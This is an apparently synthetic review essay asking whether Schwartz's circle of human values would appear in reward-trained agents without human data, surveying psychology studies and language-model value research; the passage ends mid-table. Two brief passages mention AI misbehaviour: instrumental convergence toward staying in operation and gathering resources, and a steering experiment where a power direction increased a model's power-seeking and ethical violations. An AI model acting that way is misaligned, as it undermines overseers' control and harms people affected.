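# Testing whether human-like value trade-offs arise in agents trained without human data

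## The human value circle and four explanations for it

Psychologists use "values" to mean broad goals, such as safety, pleasure or the welfare of other people, that guide what a person does across many situations. People differ in how much weight they give each goal, but the weights follow a pattern. For example, people who rank personal success high also tend to rank status high and helping the people around them lower. The social psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged ten such values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting values opposite. His *Basic Human Values* reports evidence for this circle in samples from 67 nations.

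All of those samples consist of people, so the surveys can't show whether the circle is unique to humans or would appear in anything that has several goals and cannot serve them all at once. Artificial agents offer a way to find out, because some of them learn to pursue goals without human examples. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, found that language models, the programs behind chatbots, can reproduce the circle. But these models learned from human text, so they are poor subjects for this question.

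### The ten values

In *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, Schwartz (1994) defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in a person's life. He derives them from three requirements that all individuals and societies must meet: people's biological needs, the need to coordinate with others, and what groups need to survive and run smoothly. Conformity, for instance, comes from the last two, since people who live together must hold back impulses that would hurt others. Self-direction comes from a biological need for mastery and from the independence that dealing with other people requires.

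| Value | Central goal | Requirements behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Interaction, group survival |
| Achievement | Personal success by social standards | Interaction, group survival |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Biological needs |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Biological needs |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Biological needs, interaction |
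| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Biological needs, group survival |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one knows closely | All three |
| Tradition | Respect for inherited customs and ideas | Group survival |
| Conformity | Restraint of acts that upset others or break norms | Interaction, group survival |
| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | All three |

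The circle can be divided into more or fewer than ten values. Schwartz and Bilsky's first version of the theory, *Toward a universal psychological structure of human values* (1987), had eight domains. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divides the same circle into 19 values and repeats Schwartz's original warning that the boundaries are arbitrary, because values shade into one another as colours do on a colour wheel. A test on artificial agents therefore has to check the order of the values around the circle, and has no reason to require ten of them.

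### Why a circle

Schwartz starts from the consequences of people's actions. Someone who seeks personal success is likely to neglect others who need help, so achievement conflicts with benevolence. Seeking success also tends to strengthen a person's social position and authority, and authority makes further success easier, so achievement is compatible with power. Most actions affect several values at once. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2003) gives the example of going to church, which may serve tradition, conformity, security and benevolence at the expense of hedonism, self-direction and stimulation.

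Competing values conflict within a single act. In a short restatement of the theory, Schwartz points out that people can and do pursue competing values through different acts, at different times and in different settings. This matters when measuring goals from behaviour, because two goals that exclude each other in one decision may both appear well served over a year.

Consequences of this kind explain why particular pairs of values clash or agree, but not why the whole set forms a ring. Schwartz explains the ring by the motives that neighbouring values share. Power and achievement share a concern with social esteem. Achievement and hedonism both aim at satisfaction for oneself, hedonism and stimulation at pleasant arousal, and stimulation and self-direction at novelty and mastery. Self-direction and universalism both involve relying on one's own judgement, universalism and benevolence both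 involve concern for others, and benevolence and tradition both involve devotion to one's own group. Tradition and conformity share a single wedge of the circle because both subordinate the self to what others expect. Both border on security, which stresses order. Security and power both serve to hold off uncertainty by controlling relationships and resources, and this link closes into a ring what would otherwise be a line from power to security.

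Two axes summarise the oppositions. One runs from self-enhancement (power and achievement) to self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence), and the other from openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) to conservation (security, conformity and tradition). Hedonism belongs partly to openness and partly to self-enhancement.

The circle does not determine any one person's ranking. Someone may put power first and universalism last and fit the circle as well as someone who does the reverse. A population would contradict the circle if people who ranked power high also tended to rank universalism high and achievement low. Circumstances change people's rankings, often in the pattern the circle describes. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz cites evidence that people whose jobs allow them freedom of choice come to value self-direction more and conformity less.

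It is less clear whether circumstances could also change the circle itself. Coelho, Hanel and colleagues (2018), in *Mapping the Structure of Human Values through Conceptual Representations*, suggest a hypothetical example in which achievement and benevolence, normally opposites, might be adjacent in a sample of general practitioners, who presumably need both to do well. This matters for artificial agents because a designer can build a world in which almost any two goals help or hinder each other.

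### Agents that learn from reward

Most agents that learn without human examples use reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. A simulated forager might receive one point for each apple it eats and lose five when a predator catches it. The agent's policy is the rule it learns for choosing an action based on what it observes. *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences* (Govoni, Bartashevich and colleagues, 2026) explains that "value" in this field means the total future reward an agent can expect from a situation or an action. This meaning is unrelated to Schwartz's.

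When several agents learn in the same world, their rewards can conflict. In a social dilemma, each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all of them lose if everyone does. Suppose four players have one coin each and may put it into a pot, which an experimenter then doubles and divides equally among them. A coin in the pot returns only half a coin to the player who gave it, so each player does better by keeping it, whatever the others do. Yet all four end with two coins each if everyone gives, and only one each if nobody does. With *n* players and a pot multiplied by *M*, the dilemma exists when *M* is greater than 1 and less than *n*. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (2021) describes such games as ones in which players who give more earn less than others in their group, while groups that give more earn more than other groups.

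All three of Schwartz's requirements have possible counterparts in a simulation with many agents. An artificial agent has no biology, but a designer can give it an energy store that runs down, a body that suffers damage, or a reward for visiting new places. It faces the demands of interaction as soon as its reward depends on what other agents do. Group survival also requires a group that can fail, for instance because its members use up a shared food supply.

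A solitary agent has a basis for fewer of Schwartz's values. In his derivation, only hedonism and stimulation rest on biological needs alone, and the other eight all draw on interaction or on the group. A lone forager might also have something like the personal side of security, but nothing that corresponds to benevolence or conformity. No agent without language has values in Schwartz's full sense, since he describes them as beliefs charged with feeling, which people put into words to coordinate with one another. But people and such agents could share the trade-off structure, which is the pattern of which goals rise together and which rise at each other's expense.

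### Four explanations

According to the measurement account, the circle comes from word meanings, questionnaires or statistical methods, and has little to do with motivation. This is a reasonable suspicion, because people who answer a questionnaire may rate "wealth" and "social power" alike just because the words mean similar things. *semanticfa* (2026), which introduces software for analysing questionnaires from their wording alone, describes a general theory that the meanings of survey items largely determine how the answers correlate. It also reports a preregistered study in which Hommel and Arslan trained a language model to predict such correlations for new items. The predictions correlated with the observed values at 0.59 for pairs of single items and at 0.84 for pairs of whole scales.

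Two lines of work apply the idea to values. In seven studies with 1,086 participants in Britain and Brazil, Coelho and colleagues asked people to judge what value words mean, not how much they cared about them. In one study, 109 students rated the similarity of 120 pairs of values on a scale from 0 to 100. The maps from these tasks broadly resembled Schwartz's. Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, used language models instead of respondents. The models converted the 57 items of a values questionnaire into lists of numbers. Comparisons between these lists accounted for 55% of the variance in how similar the value dimensions are in human data.

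Psychologists have mostly drawn the circle using multidimensional scaling, which places values on a flat map so that strongly correlated ones lie close together. A further worry, raised by Coelho and colleagues, is that the usual measure of fit for such a map shows only how well two dimensions can represent the data, not whether the values lie where Schwartz's theory puts them. In *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values*, Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle (2012) instead tested the circle by fitting an explicit statistical model to the pooled results of earlier studies.

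Still, the measurement account seems incomplete. Coelho and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the similarity in meaning of two values correlated at only −0.26 with the difference in importance that people gave them, accounting for about 7% of the variance. People may also have come to regard "ambition" and "helpfulness" as distant ideas because the two so often conflict in life, which could explain the overlap between meaning and motive. Testing agents without language would remove the influence of word meaning, but the statistical part of the measurement account would still need a separate control.

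The human-specific account holds that the circle comes from human biology or culture, so an AI would show it only by copying people. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) offers some support for this. It argues that living things die unless they continually rebuild themselves, so natural selection has given them internal stand-ins for fitness. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can act. On this view, human values are elaborate mechanisms that evolved from simpler ones like this, while language models have no drive to preserve themselves and merely absorb human values from text. The paper addresses the origin of values rather than their circular order, but if evolution produced the drives, it may also have produced the conflicts among them. Schwartz's restatement of the theory also lends some support, because it makes anxiety one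 of the principles behind the circle. Power, security, conformity and tradition help people cope with anxiety, while hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism and benevolence express motives free of it. It is unclear what would play the role of anxiety in a simulated forager.

The evidence from 67 nations counts against any single culture being the source of the circle, but it cannot count against biology, which all the respondents share. They also share the experience of living among other people. On the social account, the circle arises in any agents, human or not, that live among others with partly shared and partly opposed interests. This account stays closest to Schwartz's own derivation, since many of the ten values depend on interaction or on groups, and his standard example of a conflict, achievement against benevolence, involves another person. Research on animal behaviour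 gives the account some indirect support, though it falls far short of showing a circle of values. Govoni and colleagues review work in which interaction itself produces lasting differences between individuals. In that work, a consistent strategy makes an animal predictable to those it deals with, and lopsided relations can give rise to coalitions and hierarchies. The social account differs from the human-specific one over whether the problem of living together is enough to produce the pattern, or whether it takes the particular solution that human evolution found.

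According to the general account, any agent with several goals and limited means, even a solitary one, would have to give up some of one goal to get more of another. Govoni and colleagues describe the result as a Pareto front, a set of strategies that cannot do better on one goal, such as speed, without doing worse on another, such as accuracy. Goals can also support each other. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that people hold many values as means to other values, which is why one can often infer what a stranger wants from knowing a little about what else they want. If two goals require the same means, an agent will tend to advance both together.

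Instrumental convergence is a related idea in AI safety that agents with very different final goals will adopt the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and gathering resources. Heylighen rejects it, arguing that the real world has far too many interacting variables for any physical machine to compute what would maximise its goals. His objection is weaker in a small simulated world. A more immediate weakness of the general account is that scarcity alone would put every goal in conflict with every other, which doesn't explain why some are neighbours on the value circle.

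Each of these accounts could be right about part of the circle. A lone forager has to choose between new ground and ground it knows to be safe, which looks something like the trade-off between openness to change and conservation. The trade-off between self-enhancement and self-transcendence only makes sense when there are others to help or exploit. The first axis might therefore apply to agents in general and the second only to social ones, though nobody has shown this.

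### Whether anyone has run the test

Nobody appears to have tested whether human-like value trade-offs arise in agents trained without human data. Repeated searches in early December 2026 found no published experiment that trains such agents, measures several goals in their behaviour, checks for a circle against a null model (agents or data built to lack one), and compares the order of the goals with the order of human values.

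The closest attempts all use language models. *Bridging Values and Behavior* (2026), the closest in method, tests whether an artificial agent's plans show the synergies and conflicts that Schwartz's theory predicts, both in thousands of separate subgoals and in whole plans made under different preference weights. But a language model scored how much each subgoal served each value, and the analysis covers only two pairs of values, too few to reveal a circle. *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents* (2026) examines circular order. With two unstable dimensions excluded, a trained component of its system scored 0.75 on an index where 1 means a perfect match with Schwartz's order. The component also placed hedonism next to tradition, a pair that Schwartz treats as conflicting. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) looks for stable differences in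 what agents do, without using Schwartz's theory. Of 318 candidate features of behaviour, 79 were consistent across repeated runs and types of task and also differed between models. Stable differences between artificial agents can therefore be found in behaviour without a questionnaire, at least when the agents are language models.

Two common research practices make it hard to find a value circle in agents that learn from reward alone. Govoni and colleagues note that researchers usually report only the best agent or the average, and that in worlds with many agents they commonly train all of them with shared network parameters, which restricts individuality. A circle found by comparing agents consists of differences between them, which the first practice hides and the second reduces. Govoni and colleagues have also used simulated evolution to breed populations in which quite different strategies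 performed equally well. They say no one has tested whether that variety would survive if each agent learned individually by reinforcement.

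## Why models trained on human text cannot settle the question

Language models can reproduce the value circle when they answer questionnaires, and something like it appears in their internal workings. But a model could learn the whole pattern from human writing, which records the values that people tend to hold together. All four accounts therefore predict that language models can show the circle, so finding it there does not favour any of them.

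### Questionnaire answers

Rozen and colleagues gave six language models a standard human questionnaire in which respondents rate, from 1 to 6, how similar they are to each of 57 described people. They ran each model 300 times with each of five prompts and treated every run as one member of a population. They used the correlations across runs to map 19 values, then compared this map with one based on 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups. In the table below, misfit is the sum of squared distances between the two maps after alignment, so 0 would be a perfect match. The ranges cover all six models at two randomness settings.

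| Instruction added to the questionnaire | Misfit to the human map |
|---|---|
| None | 0.42–0.92 |
| Answer as someone with a given title and surname | 0.12–0.71 |
| Answer as someone of a given age, gender, occupation and hobby | 0.15–0.75 |
| Answer as a character the model has invented | 0.22–0.58 |
| Answer as someone who holds a given value | 0.10–0.23 |

Without an added instruction, the answers hardly varied between runs. GPT-4 ranked obeying rules first, though people rank it 16th, and ranked caring for close others 18th, though people rank it first. The last prompt in the table, which Rozen and colleagues call value anchoring, told the model to answer as, for example, a person who obeys all rules and laws. It gave the closest match in almost every case, although at one setting Gemma 2 27B did slightly better when prompted with ages and occupations.

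Most of the models anchored to a value in the prompt gave high scores to that value's neighbours, and the scores fell along a wave-like curve towards the opposite side of the circle. Rozen and colleagues take this as a sign that the models implicitly understand how human values relate. That seems right, but a model can understand how values relate without having goals that conflict.

A curve like this is enough to produce the circle by arithmetic. Suppose the values sit at equal intervals around a circle, and a model anchored to value *i* gives value *j* a score of cos(θᵢ − θⱼ), where θ is a value's angle. With one run for each anchor, the scores of values *j* and *k* correlate across runs at exactly cos(θⱼ − θₖ). With ten values, neighbours correlate at 0.81 and opposites at −1. To produce this pattern, the model only has to score each value by its similarity to the one in the prompt.

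In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) applied a similar method to seven models, using more than five million questions. They told each model to imagine being a person who greatly values one of the ten values, and briefly defined that value. They then mixed the answers into simulated populations and scored each population's map against the human one, with 100 as a perfect match. Scores ranged from 71 to 88. Larger models did not reliably score higher, and the mix of prompts mattered more than model size. The average score was 79 when the ten prompts had equal shares, and 83 when the shares matched the proportions of people who put each value first, with unprompted runs representing the 53% who have no dominant value.

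The same study tested whether the models' values were linked to the same behaviour as in people, using questions about charitable giving, personality and everyday habits. Agreement with the human pattern averaged 59 out of 100 when the prompt described the value. It fell to 41.5 when the model saw a questionnaire supposedly filled in by someone who held that value. Much of the agreement therefore seems to depend on stating the value in words. The study also measured behaviour only through answers to questions, so the models never had to give anything up.

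Models show little variety in their answers unless researchers supply it through prompts. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 models, each queried 150,000 times, with about 95,000 people. The models clustered tightly at or beyond the edge of the human range. Of 21 representative models, 11 varied less in their answers than any national group of people did.

*Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) left out the instructions about values and found little resemblance between models and people. In the study, 35 people and 12 models sorted 140 moral statements into nine columns by importance. Each column had a fixed number of places, so moving one statement up pushed another down. Each model completed 20 sorts. The correlation between the human and model layouts never exceeded 0.37, and the correlation between the distances within them never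 exceeded 0.18. Two models produced the same order so consistently that they had no structure to compare.

This result is weaker evidence against a value circle in models than it looks. The human layout came from three shared viewpoints among the 35 participants, which is a different structure from Schwartz's circle. The human variation was also between individuals, while each model's variation was between repeated runs of the same system. Even if a model has absorbed the human pattern, random variation in its answers may not match the ways people differ. The rankings were also sensitive to prompt wording. When Zheng and colleagues reworded the prompt for GPT-5.1, its average ranking correlated with the original at only 0.10 at one setting and 0.30 at the other.

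### Value directions inside models

Besides using questionnaires, researchers can look for values in a model's activations, the numbers that pass through it as it produces text. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) took the average activations over answers that expressed a value and subtracted the average over answers that did not, for each of ten values. They could then push the activations in the resulting direction to make the model express the value more. They found one direction using prompts that told the model to prioritise the value and another using prompts that did not, then separated what the two directions had in common from how they differed.

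In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, two dimensions captured 72.5% of the variance among the ten shared directions, compared with about 22% expected for ten unrelated directions of equal length. The values also fell into groups that loosely fit Schwartz's theory, whose layout accounted for roughly 60–70% of the variation in the positions of the four broad groups. The directions that captured the differences between prompted and unprompted answers did not form a circle. Han and colleagues link the effect of prompting partly to a general tendency to follow instructions.

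*Steering Geometry* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which directions for compatible values roughly align and those for conflicting values have low or negative similarity.

These directions affect what models do. In a benchmark, pushing a model towards power increased power-seeking and violations of ethical rules, while pushing it towards benevolence reduced both. But this doesn't explain why a direction lies close to some directions and far from others. Han and colleagues also used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to label the values expressed in answers, so the result depends partly on how that model applies value words.

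In *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid imposing Schwartz's list. They used language models to extract values from text that other models had written, and to score 693 "subjects", made by combining 33 models with 21 value-anchoring prompts. The scores yielded five factors: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. They fitted a circle to these factors, with social responsibility near rule-following and risk-taking opposite it.

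The five factors differ in content from Schwartz's values, but the opposition between taking risks and following rules looks much like his axis from openness to conservation. The five-factor system also fits poorly. It scored 0.68 on an index where researchers usually want at least 0.90, compared with 0.56 for Schwartz's four broad groups and 0.23 for his ten values. The five factors cannot be read as goals that the models developed independently, because both the models that wrote the answers and the models that scored them were trained on human text.

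### How a model could learn the circle from text

People's priorities affect what they write and what others write about them. An obituary might praise someone as kind, fair and loyal, while a business profile might describe its subject as ambitious, successful and influential. A language model learns to predict such text, and learning which descriptions go together improves its predictions. When asked to answer as an ambitious person, it can then rate items about success and influence highly and items about helping others lower. A researcher who repeats this with many values will find that the correlations arrange them in a circle. The model has never had to sacrifice one goal for another, because rating one item highly doesn't prevent it from rating every other item highly.

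*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) reports that models can often identify which trait or value a standard questionnaire item measures, but that their accuracy was close to chance on a set of more realistic scenarios and responses. Consistent answers to a standard questionnaire may therefore reflect recognition of what the items measure. The models' training data presumably also includes descriptions of Schwartz's theory, which is widely published.

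It may seem surprising that a circle could come from word statistics alone, but Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, show how this happens with the months of the year. They start from how often two words appear near each other, compared with chance:

log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ)

Here Pᵢⱼ is the probability that words *i* and *j* appear together, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their separate probabilities. Simple word-embedding models compress a table of these scores into a list of numbers for each word. The score for two months depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year, so December and January score higher than December and June. Karkada and colleagues prove that the strongest patterns in a table like this are a cosine wave and a sine wave that each complete one cycle a year. Each month's leading coordinates are therefore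 (cos θ, sin θ), where θ is the month's position in the year expressed as an angle, so the months lie on a circle. They found this circle in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and inside large language models.

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other kinds of symmetry and recovers music theory's circle of fifths from how chords occur together. This circle is not evidence that the chords, or the models that represent them, have competing motives.

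Neither paper tested values, which are harder than months because people often mention opposing values together precisely because they conflict, as in a debate about freedom and security. Rozen and colleagues similarly note that texts may present several sides of a dilemma, and that earlier studies of values in newspapers and social media did not necessarily find the relations that Schwartz's theory predicts. A model that used only co-occurrence might therefore place some opposing values too close together. But a large language model can also use other information, such as grammar and the context in which people choose one value over another.

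Language models increasingly act as agents and may have goals of their own, so some of their conflicts could be real. The experiments by Han and colleagues show that value directions can affect choices. But even a model with real goals would have learned from text how people combine them. If its goals formed a circle, researchers would not know whether competition among the goals had produced the circle or the model had copied it.

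### Recovering values from words alone

Several studies recover part of the circle from language without giving any agent a choice between goals. Pellert and colleagues converted questionnaire items into numbers and used them to draw a map, which resembled one based on people from 49 countries. Converting the whole questionnaire took less than 20 minutes on an ordinary 2018 laptop.

In the raw numbers, values on opposite sides of the circle were not negatively correlated. Almost all items looked similar, partly because they share the same style and phrasing. Pellert and colleagues therefore subtracted the average of all items from each one. This removes what the items have in common, but it also guarantees that some pairs will be negatively related, so the order of the values around the map is better evidence than the presence of opposites.

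Word counts give a similar result. Chen and Ye (2025), in *From Affect to Values*, asked 230 Chinese speakers to write about their guiding principles and the activities they wished to pursue. They counted words associated with each of the ten values and reversed the count in sentences with a negative meaning. The resulting map had a similarity of 0.91 to Schwartz's circle, on a measure where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.976 for the same people's questionnaire answers. However, the word counts were at best weakly related to individuals' own ratings of the ten values, with correlations from −0.11 to 0.19.

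The high similarity score calls for caution because the mapping method builds in the expected layout. The underlying correlations look less like conflicts. In the word counts, openness to change correlated with conservation at 0.30, and self-enhancement correlated with self-transcendence at 0.27, although the values in each pair should oppose each other. In the questionnaire answers, both correlations were close to zero before centring (subtracting each person's average score). A map can therefore look like the value circle even when people who write more about one value also write more about its opposite.

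A language model's scores on a values questionnaire could reproduce the relations among the items while revealing little about the model. *COMPASS 2.0* (2026) examines a similar problem in clinical psychology, where some methods score interviews by how closely the speech matches questionnaire items, such as symptoms of depression. In two samples of interviews, the relations among the scores followed the wording of the items more closely than they followed people's own reports.

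### Filtering the training text

One possible reply is to remove values from the training text and check whether the circle still appears. If it does, the model might seem to have produced the pattern without copying it.

Karkada and colleagues ran a version of this test with months, removing all the co-occurrences between months from the Wikipedia statistics. The months still formed a circle in the correct order, because their co-occurrences with other words also contained the missing information. For example, "ski" appears more often with December than with August, and "beach" does the reverse. A few strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The deletion changes only 144 entries in a very large table, while the main seasonal pattern draws on every word related to the time of year.

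Values probably leave even more traces, because so much writing is about what people do and why. A story about a manager who takes credit for a colleague's work and wins a promotion shows a conflict between achievement and benevolence without using either word. Han and colleagues found units in a model that were associated with achievement and responded to mentions of personal projects, effort and overcoming setbacks, even when the text did not name achievement.

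A stricter filter would remove every word connected with a value. Chen and Ye's dictionary lists 8,906 such words, including ordinary ones like "health". Words linked to each of Schwartz's four broad groups made up between 9% and 18% of their participants' writing, so the filter would remove much of what people write about their lives. It would probably also have to cover every language in the training data, since the directions that Han and colleagues extracted from English text also worked in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean. It would also have to cover the human feedback that developers use after the initial training, which Rozen and colleagues suggest as another possible source of the pattern.

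The proof for months covers only the removal of a small number of links, so a more thorough filter could still work. A developer who also removed all the seasonal words could presumably erase the circle. Doing the same for values would mean removing most writing about human conduct. If the circle then disappeared, the model might simply have lost the language it needed to understand the questions. Researchers would have to infer its goals from its behaviour instead, and they can do that with agents that never learned from human text.

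## How well the circle holds in people, and what an agent would have to match

People don't match the textbook circle exactly, so before training any agents, researchers need to decide how close a match to require of them. *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change* (Bardi, Lee and colleagues, 2009) notes that only one of the 40 samples in an early study by Schwartz had all ten values in the predicted order. A benchmark that required a perfect circle would therefore reject nearly every human sample.

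The evidence also covers three different things the circle may describe: how people differ from one another, how one person ranks their own values, and how those rankings change over time. An agent could match people in one of these ways but not the others.

### Differences between people

In the largest test of the circle, Steinmetz and colleagues gathered 318 tables of correlations among the ten values, covering 251,239 people in 65 countries. Of these, 95 came from the biennial European Social Survey. The tables differed too much to average into one, so Steinmetz and colleagues sorted them into eight clusters with similar correlations and estimated a single table for each. They then fitted a circle on which the correlation between two values falls as the angle between them grows. They preferred this to multidimensional scaling because earlier work had found that scaling tends to produce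 circular maps.

In the table below, a misfit under 0.06 is acceptable. The last column gives the estimated correlation between values on opposite sides of the circle.

| Cluster | Tables | Misfit | Match to Schwartz's order | Correlation of opposites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordic and other samples, mostly students | 36 | Not available | Good | −1.00 |
| Eastern European, nearly all from the European Social Survey | 43 | 0.080 | Very bad | 0.11 |
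| Culturally diverse, no clear profile | 36 | 0.092 | Very bad | 0.32 |
| Latin European, Latin American and German-speaking, mostly students | 47 | 0.046 | Very good | −0.11 |
| European, from other surveys | 35 | 0.094 | Good | −0.03 |
| German-speaking and Nordic, mostly from the European Social Survey | 50 | 0.057 | Good | −0.20 |
| Latin European and English-speaking | 54 | 0.000 | Good | 0.04 |
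| English-speaking and Latin American, mostly students | 17 | 0.038 | Bad | 0.62 |

Three clusters, containing 151 of the 318 tables, fitted a circle well and had the values in roughly the right order. Two clusters, containing 79 tables, clearly failed. In both, power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation and self-direction formed one group, and the remaining five values formed another.

A good statistical fit does not guarantee that the values are in the right order. In the last cluster, the fit was good, but all ten values fell in one half of the circle and security lay between universalism and tradition. In the European cluster from other surveys, only security was out of place, yet the fit was poor. An agent study therefore has to check both the fit and the order of the values.

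Even the three good clusters had small errors. In two of them, self-direction lay between hedonism and stimulation, although the three values were so close together that their order was uncertain. The tables within most clusters still varied considerably, so a good result for a cluster does not mean every sample in it would fit. Neither culture nor the choice of questionnaire alone explained the differences between clusters.

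### Whether opposite values conflict

In the three good clusters, the correlation between opposite values ranged from −0.20 to 0.04, so people who rated a value highly were barely less likely than anyone else to rate its opposite highly. This fits poorly with the claim that opposite values conflict, but it is compatible with a circular pattern of correlations, which statisticians call a circumplex. A circumplex only requires opposites to correlate less than other pairs do, whether their correlation is negative, zero or positive.

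Steinmetz and colleagues suggest that response styles may hide some of the conflict. Some people give high ratings to almost everything, which pushes all the correlations up. Suppose a person's general level of rating accounts for a share *s* of the variance in each value, and what remains of two opposite values correlates at *ρ*. If the general level is independent of the rest, the observed correlation is

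r = s + (1 − s)ρ

When *s* is one third and *ρ* is −0.5, the observed correlation is zero. The raw ratings can therefore show no sign of a substantial conflict, and centring them can make the conflict look stronger than it is.

The general level of a person's ratings may also reflect something about that person. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, compared raw and centred ratings in six samples. Between 76% and 100% of the raw correlations among the ten values were positive in each sample, and the lowest correlation in each ranged from −0.33 to 0.05. In the largest sample, 54,673 adults in 29 European countries, people with higher average ratings also reported a stronger sense of direction in life (a correlation of 0.22) and felt more positive about themselves (0.24). Borg and Bardi suggest that values may guide these people more strongly.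 However, a tendency to agree with every statement would produce the same correlations.

The human data therefore support a claim about relative priorities. People who give one value more priority relative to their others tend to give its opposite less, but they do not necessarily care less about the opposite in absolute terms.

The same distinction applies to agents. A skilled forager may find both more food and more shelter than a less skilled one, even if each has to give up some food to get more shelter. Richer households likewise spend more on both housing and travel, though each household must cut one to spend more on the other.

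### Samples with only one clear axis

Strack and Dobewall (2012), in *The Value Structure in Socioeconomically Less Developed European Countries*, analysed 98 European Social Survey samples collected in 33 countries between 2002 and 2008. They rotated Schwartz's two axes by 45 degrees. One new axis runs from personal values, such as achievement and stimulation, to social values, such as benevolence and conformity. The other runs from growth values, which include self-direction and universalism, to protection values, which include security and power.

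The personal–social axis accounted for 10% to 29% of the variance in people's answers. The growth–protection axis accounted for 22% in Austria in 2002 but 2% in Turkey in 2008. In nine samples, from Hungary, Romania, Slovakia, Turkey and Ukraine, it accounted for less than 5%, about the share of a single question in the 21-question survey, so the values in these samples lay almost along a line instead of in a circle.

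The growth–protection axis was weaker in less developed countries. Its share of the variance correlated at 0.76 with an index that combined national income, insecure employment, women's seats in parliament, broadband access and research jobs. Strack and Dobewall conclude that the conflict between personal and social values is universal, but the one between growth and protection is not.

The second part of that conclusion is less secure than it looks from the numbers. The growth–protection axis tended to be weaker in samples where people gave every question a similar rating (a correlation of −0.71). Strack and Dobewall discuss the possibility that people with less experience of questionnaires draw fewer distinctions between the questions, whatever their motives. Their result is also not fully independent of the failed Eastern European cluster, because both rely heavily on the same survey.

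Agents in a population might also differ only in how much they serve themselves or others. The population would then resemble some human samples without showing a circle.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave the 19-value questionnaire to 9,590 people aged 11 to 60 for *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*. Both axes appeared on a map of the centred answers, with self-enhancement opposite self-transcendence and openness opposite conservation, but some values were in unexpected places. Being reliable and trustworthy, which Schwartz counts as a form of benevolence, lay between self-enhancement and conservation, on the other side of the map from caring for close others. Personal and societal security lay near universalism.

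Wang and colleagues attribute these positions to the importance of trustworthiness for success in Chinese culture and to a close link between personal and collective security. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the map.

Wang and colleagues also compared each age group's map with the overall map, using an index on which scores above 0.90 indicate high similarity. People aged 51 to 60 scored only 0.78 on one dimension and 0.48 on the other. Wang and colleagues suggest that the difference could reflect this generation's childhood during the Cultural Revolution, but the group contained only 91 people. Sample size may also explain some earlier failures. In previous work they describe, five of six Chinese samples fitted the circle relatively poorly, while a new sample of 10,652 students supported it.

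### One person's priorities

Correlations across people cannot show whether the circle describes any one person's priorities. *Does the Value Circle Exist Within Persons or Only Across Persons?* (Borg, Bardi and Schwartz, 2017) tests this with unfolding, a method that places people and values on one map. Each person's point lies closest to the values that person rates highest. If the values form a circle, someone near power must also be fairly near achievement and far from universalism, so their ratings should fall gradually from their top value towards the opposite side. Unfolding does not assume a circle, so it could have produced another arrangement.

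The values formed a circle in all five samples, largely in the predicted order, and the map represented most individuals well. The samples were 327 psychology students and 69 other students in Britain, 2,261 British residents, 151 American adults and 75 Iranian students. Mapping individuals' ratings is a stricter test than the usual mapping of correlations across people. Borg and Bardi explain that a map that fits individuals' ratings in this way implies the usual map, but not the reverse.

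However, everyone in a sample shares one map, so a single person's ten ratings could not establish the circle alone. The flat circle also depends on centring. When Borg and Bardi mapped the 69 students' raw ratings, the circle appeared in three dimensions but not in two. The third dimension mainly reflected how high each person's ratings were overall.

People's ratings of their general priorities also don't closely match their behaviour. Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2018), in *Testing the circular structure and importance hierarchy of value states*, asked 374 people during their daily lives about the values behind what they were doing, collecting reports on 13,873 acts. The circle appeared in acts that people had chosen freely but not in the others. The ranking of values in these acts also differed substantially from people's general priorities, apparently because it depended more on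 the situation.

This is the closest human counterpart to inferring an agent's goals from its choices, though it still relies on what people say about their actions. It suggests an agent study should count only moments when the agent has a real choice. If a forager runs from a predator because every other path is blocked, researchers can't learn from that how it weighs safety against food.

*Between‐ and within‐person structures of value traits and value states* (Skimina, Cieciuch and Revelle, 2021) later compared four versions of the circle in three overlapping samples of 218 to 449 adults. It analysed general and momentary priorities, each between people and within a person. All four structures were stable over time and partly matched Schwartz's circle. Skimina and colleagues argue that momentary priorities within a person are the most accurate test of the theory, which makes sense because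 Schwartz starts from the conflicts people meet when they act.

### Changes over time

If opposite values conflict, a person who comes to care more about one should come to care relatively less about the other. Bardi and colleagues tested this by measuring the values of four groups twice and mapping the changes.

| Group | People | Time between measurements | Main departures from the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
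| School pupils in and near Germany | 811 | Nine months | Power and achievement changed places, as did universalism and benevolence |
| British students | 129 | One year | Universalism and benevolence changed places; achievement had no clear position |
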